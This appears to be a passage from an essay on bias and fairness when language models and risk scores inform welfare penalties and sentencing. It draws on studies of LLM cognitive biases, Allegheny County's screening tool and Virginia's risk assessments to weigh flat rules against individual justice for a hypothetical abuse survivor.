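Sympathy for a victim can distort judgment too. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five language models for the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to think better of people because someone has harmed them. In two versions of a story, a student called Lucia lets a classmate use her iPad. The classmate returns it in one version and breaks it in the other. Lucia behaves the same way in both, but every model rated her character higher when she was the victim. On a nine-point scale, the increase ranged from 0.5 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. People in an earlier experiment had raised their ratings by about 0.5.

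Liu also looked for halo effects, in which one impressive trait affects judgments about something else. The models awarded employees 1.6 to 3 times as much compensation when the company that discriminated against them was prestigious, and human juries awarded about 3 times as much. DeepSeek sentenced a doctor who embezzled to about 3.1 years in prison and a receptionist who embezzled to about 2.1, while the other models that answered gave the two almost equal sentences.

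The models seemed fairer than people in one respect. People tend to think less of a woman assaulted by a man if she had agreed to some intimacy beforehand, but the models' ratings showed no such penalty. However, only two of the five models gave usable ratings for both versions of that story, because the others often refused to answer.

The sizes of these effects are rough estimates, because there were only ten answers per version and the human figures came from separate studies. It is harder to dismiss the fact that all five models favoured Lucia. The threat against Mara is a reason to excuse her signature, but it isn't evidence about her honesty in general. If she and Dev, the other claimant, disagreed about who had applied first, a model that trusted victims more would unfairly side with her.

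### The case for ignoring circumstances

An agency could avoid both problems by charging everyone the same penalty for a false signature, without asking about their circumstances. Claimants would know the penalty in advance, and nobody would have to describe a beating to a stranger. The amount would not depend on which official or model handled the file.

An agency that considers people's accounts of hardship may reward whoever tells the best story. A claimant with a lawyer might submit two clear pages about a threat, while someone who has lived with a violent man for years might write only "he made me". A practised liar could do better than either. These are good reasons for some formalism in both judges and language models.

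But the principle of treating like cases alike doesn't settle which cases are alike. If Mara signed under threat and another claimant signed out of greed, a flat penalty treats two very different acts the same. The computer scientist Reuben Binns appeals to individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits instead of generalising from other cases. A risk score can't meet this standard however accurate it is. Mara's 33% describes a group of people with records like hers, and adding more items to the program only makes the group smaller.

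The strength of each side's case depends on the stakes. For a £5 late fee, a flat rule is probably best, because the burden of an inquiry into someone's life would outweigh the £5 it could save them. For a penalty that could leave Mara without food, the unfairness of ignoring the threat matters much more than the loss of predictability, especially if the agency publishes the exception.

But individual justice burdens people with terrible histories the most. A claimant who made an honest mistake can explain it in a sentence, but Mara may have to describe the abuse to the agency, then to a landlord and a court, and perhaps prove it each time. If she says nothing, she is penalized, but speaking creates a record that other people may use for purposes she never agreed to.

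*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) recounts how Allegheny County addressed this worry at community meetings, where presenters explained that the screening tool only used data the county had already collected and owned. That may have reassured people who feared new surveillance, but it would be little comfort to a mother who had once asked the county for counselling without expecting the visit to affect a score years later. The outside participants named in the county's evaluation included service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge, but not parents.

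### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to keep predictions out of decisions about blame. Allegheny County does this in part, because the investigator who visits a family never sees the score. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares the county's screening tool with another of its programs, Hello Baby, which uses predictions to offer families early support before anyone has accused them of anything. A high score in Hello Baby leads to an offer of help instead of an investigation, although a family may still dislike being on the list.

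Virginia has tried to use risk scores only for leniency. Garrett and Monahan (2018), in *Judging Risk*, examined 8,443 non-violent offenders whom the state could assess. Of these, 3,396 scored low enough for an alternative to prison, and judges gave one to 1,433 of them, usually time in a local jail. Anyone whose hardship pushes her score over the limit still loses the chance of a milder sentence. Youth also raises predicted risk, though many people think it lowers blame. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac estimated that if Virginia's judges had always followed the program, the largest change would have been more imprisonment of defendants under 23 relative to older defendants.

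Those judges protected young defendants by departing from the program's advice, which is an argument for human review. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) offers another from Allegheny, where a fault caused the system to display some wrong scores for a time. Screeners' decisions fitted the correct scores better than the displayed ones, so the screeners were clearly using other information. But human discretion has its own biases. When Virginia's judges departed from the program's advice, Black defendants tended to get longer sentences.

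Review is also less useful if the reviewer has already seen a score. Skeem's judges were free to decide as they liked, but the risk information still led them to count poverty against the defendant. Government Technology's *Risk Assessment Algorithms Can Unfairly Impact Court Decisions* reports a study suggesting that judges may change their priorities this way without realizing it. The agency could reduce this danger by having an official decide how much to blame Mara, and record the decision, before seeing a prediction.

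Neither measure spares Mara from telling her story. To spare her, the agency should ask only when the answer could change the decision. Weighing the distress a question causes against the benefit of asking it supports the same rule. If the agency waives all penalties below £50 and Mara's would be £40, it has no reason to ask. If hers would be £400, it can begin with "Did anyone make you sign?", which she can answer without describing her marriage. The official could then record that the agency accepted a plea of duress and leave out the beatings.

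Even that short note would raise Mara's risk if the agency fed it into the fraud program, so the agency would have to keep it out. Storing so little information also makes it harder to check later whether survivors are treated fairly. An agency could count accepted and rejected pleas without recording names. It would then notice a sudden rise in rejections, but couldn't tell from the counts whether any particular rejection was right.
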